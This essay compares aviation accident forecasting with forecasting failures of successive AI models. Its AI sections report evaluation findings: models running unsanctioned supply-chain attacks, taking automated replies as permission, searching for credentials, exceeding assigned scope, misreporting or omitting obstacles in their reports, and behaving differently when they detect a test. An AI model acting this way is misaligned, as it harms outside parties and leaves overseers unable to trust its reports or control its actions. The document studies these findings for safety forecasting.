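# Which aviation forecasting practices work for successive AI models, and which fail

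## How aviation forecasts accidents, and how AI model releases differ

Accident forecasting in aviation means estimating how often aircraft will fail and in what ways. Manufacturers do it when they design an airliner, regulators when they decide whether to approve one or to ground it after a crash, and airlines when they plan maintenance. All of them work mainly from the record of past flights. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) would also like to know what will go wrong before they release a model. They release new models every few weeks or months, some of them to enormous numbers of people at once. How much they can borrow from aviation depends partly on how closely forecasting an AI model's failures resembles forecasting an airliner's.

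### Counting failures

The basic quantity is the failure rate: failures divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use over which someone counts the failures, such as flights, engine hours or AI sessions. In Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025*, the manufacturer's yearly count for jets that carry more than 40 passengers, the year 2025 has 35.2 million flights and three fatal accidents, or 0.09 fatal accidents per million flights. A simple forecast multiplies the rate by the exposure to come:

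expected failures = (past failures ÷ past exposure) × future exposure

Air traffic grew by about 4 percent between 2024 and 2025. If it grows by the same percentage again, to about 36.6 million flights, and the fatal accident rate stays the same, the expected number of fatal accidents would be 3.1.

Every number in that sum depends on what Airbus chose to count. Airbus leaves out the crash of a Boeing 787 in June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause. Including it would raise the count to four and the rate to 0.11. Airbus also leaves out sabotage, terrorism, suicide and military action. It omits test, training, ferry and demonstration flights from the denominator, which therefore contains only service experience, meaning a design's record in ordinary use.

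Counts this small vary a lot from year to year. Hull losses (accidents that destroy an aircraft or damage it beyond economic repair) fell from 12 in 2024 to 6 in 2025, but an unchanged risk could easily produce that drop. If hull losses occurred independently at a constant average of nine a year, the yearly count would typically differ from nine by about three, the square root of nine. Airbus therefore uses ten-year moving averages and warns against inferring a trend from a single year.

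Forecasting accidents from a ten-year average assumes that they come from a stationary process, one in which the rate and kinds of failure stay the same over time. No real fleet meets this condition exactly, so the forecast is useful only if the fleet comes close enough over the forecast period.

Because accidents are rare, safety analysts also look at precursors, which are minor events that share causes with a later serious accident. For example, a cockpit warning might come on briefly at the gate, and months later the chafed wire that triggered it might disable an instrument in flight. Precursors are much more frequent than accidents, which makes them attractive to count, but analysts can identify an event as a precursor only after the later accident.

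### Technology transitions

A technology transition is the period in which a new kind of design enters service and can fail in ways its predecessors did not. Jet engines let the de Havilland Comet, which entered service in 1952, fly at heights where repeatedly pressurizing the cabin cracked its metal skin, and two Comets broke up in flight in 1954. The Airbus A320 brought fly-by-wire controls into airline service in 1988. These controls put computers between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces, so a software error, or a pilot's misunderstanding of what the software would do, could now cause an accident.

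Projecting the old accident rate forward fails when a new generation of aircraft arrives. Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit and control technology. The rate of fatal accidents through loss of control in flight fell by 91 percent from the third generation (electronic displays, from 1980) to the fourth (fly-by-wire). The rate of collisions with terrain by aircraft under control fell by 87 percent from the second generation to the third. An analyst who had applied the older jets' record to the A320 would have predicted far too many loss-of-control accidents, and would have had no past cases from which to estimate how often the new flight-control computers would mislead a crew. The size of these drops calls for some caution, because Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of fourth-generation flights in 2025 and training and regulation improved over the same decades, as Airbus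 itself points out.

A new design also starts with no record of its own. The ten-year average for fourth-generation jets is now 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, or one in every 25 million flights. All fourth-generation jets together made about 21 million flights in 2025. A single new type, with a few dozen aircraft in its first year, would have to fly for a very long time before its accident count meant much. Airbus starts each generation's accident-rate curve in the tenth year after entry into service, so the curve for fly-by-wire jets begins in 1997 and leaves out the years of the transition itself.

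AI has had at least one measurable change of this sort. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores on more than 50 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without such reasoning. The index measures what models can do and doesn't count failures, so it is only indirect evidence that the kinds of failure changed too.

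### The forecasting practices

Engineers, regulators and, more recently, AI developers have several ways of forecasting failures despite these difficulties:

- Manufacturers and regulators predict the reliability of a new jetliner from the record of earlier ones, which John Downer, a scholar of technological risk, thinks possible only because of design stability, his term for the industry's reluctance to depart from designs with a long service record.
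- After an accident, a regulator can multiply an estimated failure rate by the flights that the whole fleet has still to make, and so estimate how many more accidents to expect if nobody fixes the fault.
- Authorities let an aircraft do riskier things, such as crossing an ocean on two engines, once its engines have run for long enough with few enough failures.
- When a software update changes how an aircraft or an AI model behaves, reviewers can treat the update as a new design and ask again how it may fail.
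- Crews and companies report minor incidents so that analysts can search them for precursors.
- A regulator can demand evidence of safety before a design enters service at all.
- An AI developer can run an unreleased model on recorded conversations with its predecessor and estimate from the answers how often the new model will misbehave.

### How an airliner and an AI model reach the public

Before an airliner may carry passengers, a regulator must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. *Aircraft certification*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes the agency's process. The manufacturer presents its project once the design is mature enough, and the safety requirements in force on the date of application become the basis for certification. The manufacturer and the agency then agree on which analyses and tests will demonstrate compliance with each requirement,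 and how closely the agency's experts will be involved. Demonstrating compliance takes the longest. It includes simulations, flight tests and ground tests, such as fatigue and bird-strike tests. If the results satisfy the agency, it issues the certificate. For large aircraft, the process has a five-year limit, which the agency may extend.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides certification into seven phases in *How it Works* (2026), with a production certificate also at the end. According to the FAA, a new type takes 5 to 9 years to certify. An amended certificate, for a changed version of an older design, typically takes 3 to 5 years. The Boeing 737 MAX received an amended certificate that built on the 737 Next Generation's. Boeing applied in January 2012, and the FAA finished in March 2017.

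AI models arrive at a different pace. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and sells several lines side by side, made at least ten releases in about nine months of 2026. Epoch AI lists three versions of the Opus line, released 70 and 42 days apart: Opus 4.6 on February 5, Opus 4.7 on April 16 and Opus 4.8 on May 28. In the mid-priced Sonnet line, version 4.6 came out on February 17 and Sonnet 5 on June 30, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). The more capable Fable 5 came out on June 9, Fable 5.1 in September (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, 2026) and Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic's *Announcements*). CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up* reports the October release of a small model, Haiku 5.5. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog's roundup of releases, compares Fable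 5.2 with an Opus 5.5.

A model generation is a newly trained AI model that its developer releases as the successor to an earlier one. As with aircraft, version numbers only loosely indicate how much has changed between generations.

The rest of the industry releases models at a similar rate. TecAdmin counts eight models from four developers between November 9 and 18, 2026. Epoch AI tracked which model held the top score on its index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it, and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The lead can pass between models from the same company, as when o1 overtook OpenAI's o1-mini. Epoch counts any improvement in the score, however slight, and notes that several periods would lengthen moderately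 if it counted only statistically significant ones. The lead would still generally change within months.

*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026), from the Russian business news agency ПРАЙМ, reports that OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion on September 29, 2026, up from a little over 900 million in February. If each of these people opened one session a week, ChatGPT would accumulate as many sessions in that week as the world's jets would make flights in 34 years at the 2025 rate. A session is a much smaller event than a flight, and a bad one rarely kills anyone. Sessions are also only one possible unit. OpenAI measured outside programmers' use of its models in tokens, or fragments of words, at more than 15 billion a minute in the period of GPT-5.4. Aviation settled long ago on flights and hours as its measures of exposure, but the choice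 is still open for AI, and failure rates per user, per session and per token can move in different directions as sessions grow longer.

Those users can get different results from the same model. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it describes as one model with different levels of safeguards. Mythos 5.1 is for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Performance can also depend on the harness, the software around an AI model that gives it instructions, tools and memory. OpenAI reports that two settings raised GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. One kept the model's earlier reasoning available to it, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses the record of a long session so that the model can continue.

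With a suitable harness, a model can work as an agent, using tools to take a series of actions toward a wide range of goals. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) relays Anthropic's account that, before release, its newest model designed three working electronic devices and contributed to research on black holes. Anthropic also says that agents running an earlier version rewrote a production service in another programming language, and that about 1,000 agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem within 30 hours. These are the developer's own claims, but they cover a much wider variety of tasks than an airliner performs.

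| | Jet airliners | AI models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the underlying physics | The same aerodynamics and metal fatigue for every type; designs from two technology generations, begun in 1980 and 1988, make practically all flights (Airbus) | No comparable theory leads from design to behavior; top capability score up 14 points a year since September 2024 (Epoch AI) | Kind |
| Designs in service | 26 families in those two generations; 31,594 aircraft, including stored ones (Airbus) | 168 models released since January 2023 on one index, not all still in use (Epoch AI) | Degree |
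| Approval time against release interval | 5–9 years for a new type, 3–5 for an amended one (FAA) | About seven weeks at the top for the median leading model (Epoch AI) | Degree in pace, kind in who approves |
| Breadth of function | Transport of passengers, cargo and mail (Airbus) | Programming, electronics, mathematics and physics in one model (NDTV Profit) | Kind |
| Speed and size of deployment | Fly-by-wire jets at 59% of flights after 37 years; 35.2 million flights by all jets in 2025 (Airbus) | Sonnet 5 the default for free users on its release day (Anthropic); 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users (ПРАЙМ) | Degree |
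| Changed behavior without new hardware | Software can change, but a change to the type needs approval (EASA) | New training, safeguards, settings or harness (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Degree in means, kind in control |

### Which differences are of degree

A difference is one of degree if an AI developer could in principle remove it by doing something less or more slowly. The number of designs is the clearest example, because an AI industry with two dozen models in long service is conceivable. The two counts in the table are rough, since Airbus groups three successive versions of the Boeing 737 into one family, while Epoch AI counts small and large models of one series separately. The fleet total is also a manufacturer's figure, and it omits business jets and some airliners for which Airbus has no data.

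The shortest typical aircraft certification, for an amended type, takes three years. In that time, about 22 AI models would lead Epoch AI's index in succession if each led for the median period. But the interval between releases isn't equivalent to the time a regulator takes over an application, since a developer may test a model for months while its previous one is on sale. A closer parallel is how long a design stays in use. TecAdmin gives November 9, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2, which guarantees it one year of use, whereas fly-by-wire jets have been building a service record since 1988.

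Deployment also differs in scale, but this is again a difference of degree. Factories deliver airliners one at a time, so a new type's exposure grows over years, and a fault may come to light while the fleet is small. Anthropic made Sonnet 5 the default model for all its free users and its Pro subscribers on the day of release. With so many users from the start, even rare failures can occur many times right away. A failure that happened once in a million sessions or flights would happen 1,200 times a week at ChatGPT's scale, assuming one session per user, and about 35 times a year among the world's jet flights. Developers can slow the growth in exposure with a staged release, giving a new model to few users or with few permissions at first and widening access later. Access to Mythos 5.2 is also limited, to organizations that pass a verification program, but that limit is a standing condition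 rather than the first stage of a wider release.

### Which differences are of kind

AI and aviation would still differ in other ways if developers released only one model a decade. Engineers can calculate much of a wing's lift from its shape, its speed and the density of the air, and the same relation holds for the next wing. The chips that run an AI model also obey physical laws, but developers have no way to work out the model's behavior from its design. They choose the training data and the objective, then find out largely by testing how the model behaves. Epoch AI's straight line of 14 points a year may be a useful regularity, but it describes how fast models change, and a stationary process requires that they stay the same.

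The range of tasks a system performs determines whether anyone can list its failures in advance. Airbus names seven categories that account for most jet accidents, including runway excursions, fire, and loss of control in flight. The list can be this short because every flight has the same task. A model that writes software in one session and designs electronics in the next has no common task, and each new tool makes new failures possible. Airbus can also exclude sabotage and terrorism from its accident rate and leave them to airport security, but Anthropic cannot separate misuse from accidents so neatly. Fable's safeguards exist to stop misuse, so a request that gets past them is a product failure. People who want to misuse a model also change their approach when a safeguard blocks them, unlike physical causes of failure such as metal fatigue.

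Aviation and AI also differ in who decides whether a product is released. A manufacturer needs a regulator's approval before an airliner enters service, and again when it changes the type. OpenAI itself decided to abandon the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model too often went outside its assigned scope in tests, according to Mesazhi's *Sa njerëz e shfrytëzojnë ChatGPT gjatë javës?*, an Albanian-language news report. Some writers have proposed regulating AI as governments regulate aircraft.

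Control over later changes is even more dispersed. Airliners also run on software, so in both fields old hardware can behave in new ways. But an airline does not rewrite its aircraft's flight-control software to suit a particular route, while an AI developer's customers do something similar every day when they choose settings, write instructions and attach tools. Epoch AI's table of results lists Claude Opus 4.6 in five settings, from no extended reasoning to the maximum. Anyone counting the model's failures has to say which settings the count covers and what tools the model had.

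## Predicting a new jetliner from the record of earlier ones

Forecasters have to estimate a new airliner's crash rate from the record of older aircraft, which makes sense only if the old and new designs fail for similar reasons and at similar rates.

### Accident rates across four generations

The table shows the last available ten-year accident rates for each of the four generations of jets that Airbus distinguishes.

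| Generation | From | Defining technology | Examples | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights | Ten years ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | Comet, Boeing 707, DC-8 | 2.45 | 4.48 | about 1981 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots, automatic throttle | Boeing 727, early 737s and 747s, Concorde | 1.11 | 3.24 | about 2008 |
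| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers | Airbus A310, Boeing 757, later 737s including the MAX | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire, with software that keeps the aircraft within safe limits | Airbus A320 and A350, Boeing 777 and 787 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

Each rate is an average over the ten years ending in the year shown, so it reacts slowly to change. If a generation's true rate suddenly doubled and traffic stayed level, the average would be only 10 percent higher a year later. The first two rows end decades ago because Airbus plots a generation only for years in which that generation made more than a million flights.

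A forecaster who used each generation's last rate to predict the next generation's would have guessed too high every time, by a factor of two to eight. For a regulator, guessing too high is the safer error. However, the rows come from different decades, so they differ in era as well as design.

A jet generation's first years matter most to a forecaster, but they are the hardest to find in these data. The first point on the fly-by-wire curve, for 1997, combines any early accidents with those of later, busier years. The data begin in 1958, so they omit the two Comets that broke up in 1954. Airbus publishes a yearly rate for all jets together, which peaked in the early jet age, when accidents were more common and flights were few. There were 1.8 million flights in 1965, so one accident raised that year's rate by more than half an accident per million flights.

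Airbus builds most of the fourth-generation jets, the group with the best record, and its choice of which accidents to count favors them. The three fatal accidents it counted for 2025 all involved third-generation aircraft. It left out the crash of a Boeing 787, a fourth-generation jet, because the cause had not been established. Even if fourth-generation jets had flown as much every year for ten years as they did in 2025, they would have made only about 210 million flights. At 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, their ten-year average reflects about nine fatal accidents at most, and one more would raise it by at least a tenth.

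The other choice is where to put the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017. Airbus puts it in the third generation because it lacks the full fly-by-wire controls of an A320. That is reasonable on engineering grounds, but it counts the MAX's two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, against the older group. Sorting by year of certification would move them to the fourth generation, which would probably still have the better safety record, but by a smaller margin.

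### Why testing is not enough

In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) asks how anyone can know an airliner's reliability before it flies. The FAA requires each safety-critical system to have a mean time to failure of more than a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that on a test bench would take over 114,000 years with one system, or 114 years with a thousand running side by side.

Engineers get around this with redundancy, meaning spare components that take over when one fails. Suppose that a component has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during some period, which a test can establish. If two of them work in parallel and fail independently, the chance that both fail is

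0.0001 × 0.0001 = 0.00000001

or 1 in 100 million. So engineers test the parts, multiply, and arrive at a reliability that no test of the whole could have shown.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are independent. Birds fly in flocks, so both engines may take in birds at once, and an engine that explodes can damage the rest of the aircraft. If just one in a hundred failures of the first component also disabled the second, the chance of losing both would be about 1 in a million, a hundred times higher than the figure calculated above. Engineers trying to measure a one-in-a-hundred link would run into the same limits on testing that redundancy was supposed to get around.

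The tests of single parts also have a weakness, which Downer calls the problem of relevance. A test is informative only if it resembles real use in every way that matters, and nobody has a complete list of them. Testers check that an engine can survive bird strikes by running it at full power and firing dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture. Experts still dispute which species to use, how many, and at what speed. De Havilland's pressurization tests on the Comet had the same weakness and missed the cracking that destroyed two aircraft.

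Small mismatches of this sort matter little for ordinary products but become important at extreme reliability, as Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. A system that works 99.99 percent of the time may fail once in 10,000 hours, so its engineers need to foresee whatever happens about that often. With each further nine, they must also foresee events ten times rarer. At one failure in a billion hours, the reliability estimate can be wrong because of something nobody thought to test.

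The FAA's predictions have matched the service records of most modern aircraft types, even though by this reasoning they should be worthless. This is the paradox in Downer's title. The predictions can be checked because airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft for years, which eventually produces a long enough service record.

### How regulators use earlier designs

Downer argues that regulators really judge a new system's reliability from the performance of earlier systems rather than from the tests. They satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, then assume that the new system will be about as reliable as the old. An army likewise learns how reliable its rifles are by counting how often they have jammed. That method also assumes that the rifles will be used in similar conditions. When American infantry went to Vietnam, humidity and changing discipline undermined much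 of the data on their rifles, though the rifles were the same.

The method works on airliners only if there is enough service experience to reveal rare failures and the new design is close enough to the old for that experience to apply. Those two conditions are enough for a prediction, but making aircraft safer also requires investigating each failure and changing the design accordingly, which Downer, borrowing a term from Edward Constant, calls recursive practice. The lessons tend to be very specific, such as how metal fatigues around a certain pattern of rivets, with a certain manufacturing flaw, in moist and salty air. A manufacturer that abandons the rivet pattern can no longer apply most of what it learned about it. This is why the industry is reluctant to change designs, even when a change would save fuel.

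Nuclear reactors have neither the long operating record nor the similarity to one another that prediction requires. Downer calculates that even if all of the roughly 400 reactors operating in 2011 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, their combined hours would be only a tenth of what a statistical demonstration of safety needs. Reactors also differ so much that after Chernobyl and Fukushima, experts could argue that the accidents had little bearing on other plants.

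Predicting a new jetliner's safety from the record of earlier ones also assumes that the manufacturer still works the same way. In January 2024 a door-plug panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out bolts. That kind of failure does not depend on how closely the design resembles its predecessors. Downer takes it, with some caution about generalizing from one event, as a sign that Boeing's culture had changed. If so, the 737's long record comes from aircraft built when the company worked somewhat differently.

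### Concorde and the rule of three

Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that could not be predicted from the record of earlier ones. It cruised at 1,354 miles an hour, more than twice the speed of today's jetliners, and most of its new features followed from that speed. It needed a double-delta wing, which made it land at a steep angle, so the nose had to move out of the way for the pilots to see the runway. Air friction required heat-resistant alloys and put unprecedented fatigue loads on them. Concorde also flew higher than other airliners, which changed the demands on its pressurized cabin.

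Only 14 Concordes entered service, and until July 2000 none had a serious accident. How much did that clean record show? Statisticians have a shortcut for this, the rule of three. If each flight has the same chance p of ending in an accident, independently of the others, then the chance of n flights with no accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of such a run is the solution of

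(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. So after n uses without a failure, one can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

Concorde made about 50,000 flights, nearly all of them before the crash. Three divided by 50,000 gives an upper bound of 60 fatal accidents per million flights. So the day before the crash, 24 years without a fatal accident were still compatible with a rate more than fifty times that of the other second-generation jets, which was 1.11 per million. Lowering Concorde's bound to that rate would have required 2.7 million flights without a fatal accident, which at its pace would have taken more than a thousand years.

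Then Air France Flight 4590 crashed on takeoff from Paris. One accident in 50,000 flights is 20 per million, and Downer concludes that Concorde was an order of magnitude less reliable than conventional jets. Concorde probably was less reliable, but a single accident is weak evidence of how much. An aircraft with the second generation's average fatal accident rate would have had about a 5 percent chance of at least one such accident in 50,000 flights. Downer also picked Concorde knowing that it had crashed. His argument about the cause is stronger. Concorde housed its engines in pairs, which regulations forbid in other jetliners, and this contributed to the disaster.

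In his comparison with the Boeing 737, he credits the 737 with about 232 million flights over Concorde's 27 years in service, which looks far too high. Interpolating between Airbus' yearly totals gives about 390 million flights by all Western-built jets in that time, so the 737 would have made some 60 percent of them, even though the 727, the DC-9 and later the MD-80 and A320 were also flying short routes in large numbers. His argument holds despite the error, since even a third of his figure would be about 1,500 times Concorde's total.

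### Fly-by-wire and composites

One objection is that airliners have changed a good deal. They have adopted fly-by-wire, and newer jets have replaced much of their aluminum with composites, such as carbon fiber set in resin. If regulators approved both without disaster, perhaps they can predict the reliability of new technology after all.

Downer replies that neither was new by the time it reached passengers. Both would have saved fuel by reducing weight, yet manufacturers waited until air forces had flown with them for decades. Slayton and Spinardi found that many aviation engineers regard the move to composites as a radical innovation, but Downer thinks this only shows how conservative the engineers' idea of radical is.

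The reply is partly right. Military flying can reveal kinds of failure that no bench test would, and engineers can fix them before an airline buys the aircraft. But it cannot show that the aircraft meets the failure rate civil regulators require. By the rule of three, even 10 million flight hours without a failure would leave room for a rate of 3 failures in 10 million hours, which is 300 times the permitted rate. A military record would also include failures, since Downer notes that military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than civil ones. And a fighter pilot's experience reveals little about how an airline crew will understand the same computers.

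The argument from design stability can also become circular. If every innovation that turned out well counts as a small step and Concorde counts as a large one, design stability can explain past outcomes but can't predict new ones. Forecasters have to judge how large a step is before the aircraft flies. Downer concedes in his door-plug essay that regulators can demand more scrutiny for a new design than for a light modification, but can never perfectly define a light modification.

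### Whether AI models can borrow a record

Forecasters could use an AI model's record to predict its successor's failure rate if the same conditions are met. The exposure condition is the easy one to meet. At one session per user per week, ChatGPT would reach three billion sessions in two and a half weeks, and three billion sessions without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a billion. Detecting failures is harder, because a harmful answer or a quietly deleted file may go unreported, while everyone notices a plane crash. "Without a failure" would therefore mean without a recorded failure.

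Developers also learn from failures. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, it also wrote a test of whether a model stays within its authorized target. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond that target in 48 percent of cases when it ran without safeguards, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. This is recursive practice much as Downer describes it, but faster than was possible in aviation.

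Stability is harder to judge. Most leading models share a basic architecture, the transformer, and developers train them in broadly similar stages. A successor sometimes behaves much like its predecessor. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers and users intend. But the new models were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. OpenAI also found that they were less resistant to jailbreaks, and it adjusted what they refuse.

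GPT-6.1 Astra, the version in between, broke the pattern. OpenAI abandoned it because it went outside its scope and, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds, because it didn't tell users accurately enough what it had done. OpenAI had reported progress on scope from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster going by the version number would have expected 6.1 to be the safest step.

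### Capability trends as forecasts

The average over many models may move predictably even if single models differ. Epoch AI's index of capabilities is an example, but the forecast depends on choosing the right trend. In September 2024, a forecaster who followed the slower trend of models without extended reasoning would have expected a gain of 12 points in two years, while the actual trend gave 28.

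The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has had the same trouble with computer security. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the length of some cyber tasks that models can do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 AISI had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. Such changes greatly affect forecasts. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 8-fold if it doubles every four.

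AISI also forecast the results of a particular test, and the forecast proved wrong within the year. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

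Flaws in the test partly explain why models beat the range sooner than AISI expected. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, among them a misconfigured router that gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network also had no security staff to respond, and AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons. These flaws do less to explain why Sol never got in while its successor always did. The change from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra was more gradual, with the median time for a successful run falling from 42.6 to 15.4 hours.

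Safety measures also show trends. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model and several hours for a later one, which the Department described as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Extending that trend would not have predicted that GPT-6.2's resistance would slip. Capability trends are also of limited use for forecasting failures, much as the range of the next airliner would be. They predict how hard a task the next model can complete, but not what it will do after it finishes the task or is told to stop.

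### Sol and Astra in two sets of tests

The clearest evidence against inheritance comes from tests that AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI found that, in simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than OpenAI's earlier models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

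A forecaster with only Sol's record would have expected about six attacks in every hundred runs of Astra, but the actual rate was twenty-nine. The increase from GPT-5.5 to Sol is less certain than it looks because GPT-5.5's zero came from fewer tests, as Eastern Eye reports. By the rule of three, zero attacks in fewer than about 48 runs would not rule out a true rate as high as Sol's.

The models' behavior changed as well as the rate. Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models, Sol and GPT-5.5, never asked, so an analyst who read all their transcripts would have found no case of a model mistaking an automated reply for consent.

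The 29.2 percent figure does not estimate how often Astra attacks anyone in ordinary use, because these were simulations and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently than it would outside one. This makes Downer's problem of relevance more awkward for AI models than for jet engines, since a bird fired at an engine from a cannon cannot recognize the test and act differently. According to Zvi, OpenAI also saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, so the problem may grow from one generation to the next.

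The two models rank the other way around in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI calls Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because of a simulation using tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its programming agent. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports that Astra drew 34 flags for more serious misbehavior in 54,218 tasks and Sol drew 73, or 6.3 and 13.5 per 10,000 tasks. If the flags were independent and the models equally prone to them, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

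Both results can be true, because most programming tasks inside a company offer few occasions for an attack on outsiders, whereas AISI set up situations in which one was possible and removed a safeguard. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits how far its results generalize. Astra drew fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. From Sol to Astra, one measure of misconduct halved and another rose more than fourfold. Sol's record would have been a poor basis for predicting either change, and its overall failure rate would not have indicated the direction of each.

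AISI's conclusion is close to Downer's. It found information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing a new model, but a full assessment would also have to find failures that no earlier model had shown. How to do that remains, in AISI's words, "an urgent and open technical question".

### Failures that persist as models improve

Some failures do carry over, and a cockpit benchmark suggests which. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on simulated emergencies in two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44-180. In the scenario, a human pilot flies while the model reads instruments and sets switches. The models did not get the emergency procedures and had to rely on what they knew. Each attempted 73 tasks three times. A run counted as a success only if the model reached every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. Breaking a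 rule failed the run even if the model later undid the effects. Success rates ranged from 12.3 to 72.6 percent, with GPT-5.6 Sol at the top.

The researchers then read all 557 failed runs of four of the models. In many, the model left out a step that it had carried out in another run. In others, it gave a reason for departing from the handbook that was sensible in general but wrong for that aircraft. One model left a standby battery off while restoring power because it thought this was part of the procedure for an electrical fire. Unmet goals and broken rules with no stated reason fell from 526 in the weakest of the four models to 114 in the strongest, while those with a stated reason stayed between 117 and 164.

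Some of the wrong reasons recurred across models. Yuan and colleagues grouped the 20 tasks from the four scenarios in which at least three of the four models had made the same type of mistake. They then plotted all 12 models' success on these tasks against their overall success. The fitted line had a slope of 0.38, compared with 1.23 for the remaining 53 tasks, so a model that was 10 points better overall was typically about 4 points better on the tasks with shared mistakes and 12 points better on the others.

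These results are mixed evidence for inheritance. An overall score would have been a bad forecast for the 20 tasks, because it implied far more improvement than there was. But anyone who had read the failures of three models could have guessed where a fourth would go wrong, even one from another company. Perhaps the models had learned the same generalities about aircraft from similar texts. If so, a record of failures sorted by cause would be more useful to a forecaster than a failure rate.

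The low slope is partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked scenarios that fairly strong models had failed, which holds down strong models' scores. Sol was not among the four models whose failures they read, so its result is a fairer check. Sol succeeded in 40 percent of runs on the 20 tasks and in 80 percent on 20 others that the weakest models had found equally hard.

The study mostly compares models from different makers, but it includes one successive pair from the Chinese developer Z.AI. GLM-5.1 succeeded in 53.0 percent of runs and its successor, GLM-5.2, in 45.7 percent. With 219 runs each, that difference could be chance. GLM-5.1 broke a safety rule in 8 runs and GLM-5.2 in 22, which is harder to attribute to chance, although each task was run three times and those runs are not fully independent. The two models achieved almost the same average share of the goals,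 so a buyer who looked only at that average would have considered them equivalent.

### The European Union's test of similarity

European rules already let developers rely on an earlier model's record, within limits. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the European Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer that can show that a new model is a "similarly safe or safer model" may skip some of the work, notably evaluation by independent evaluators from outside the company.

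The comparison must start from a safe reference model, which either went through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result or was on the market before the code came out. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially add to the risk. Finally, the new model must have no known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

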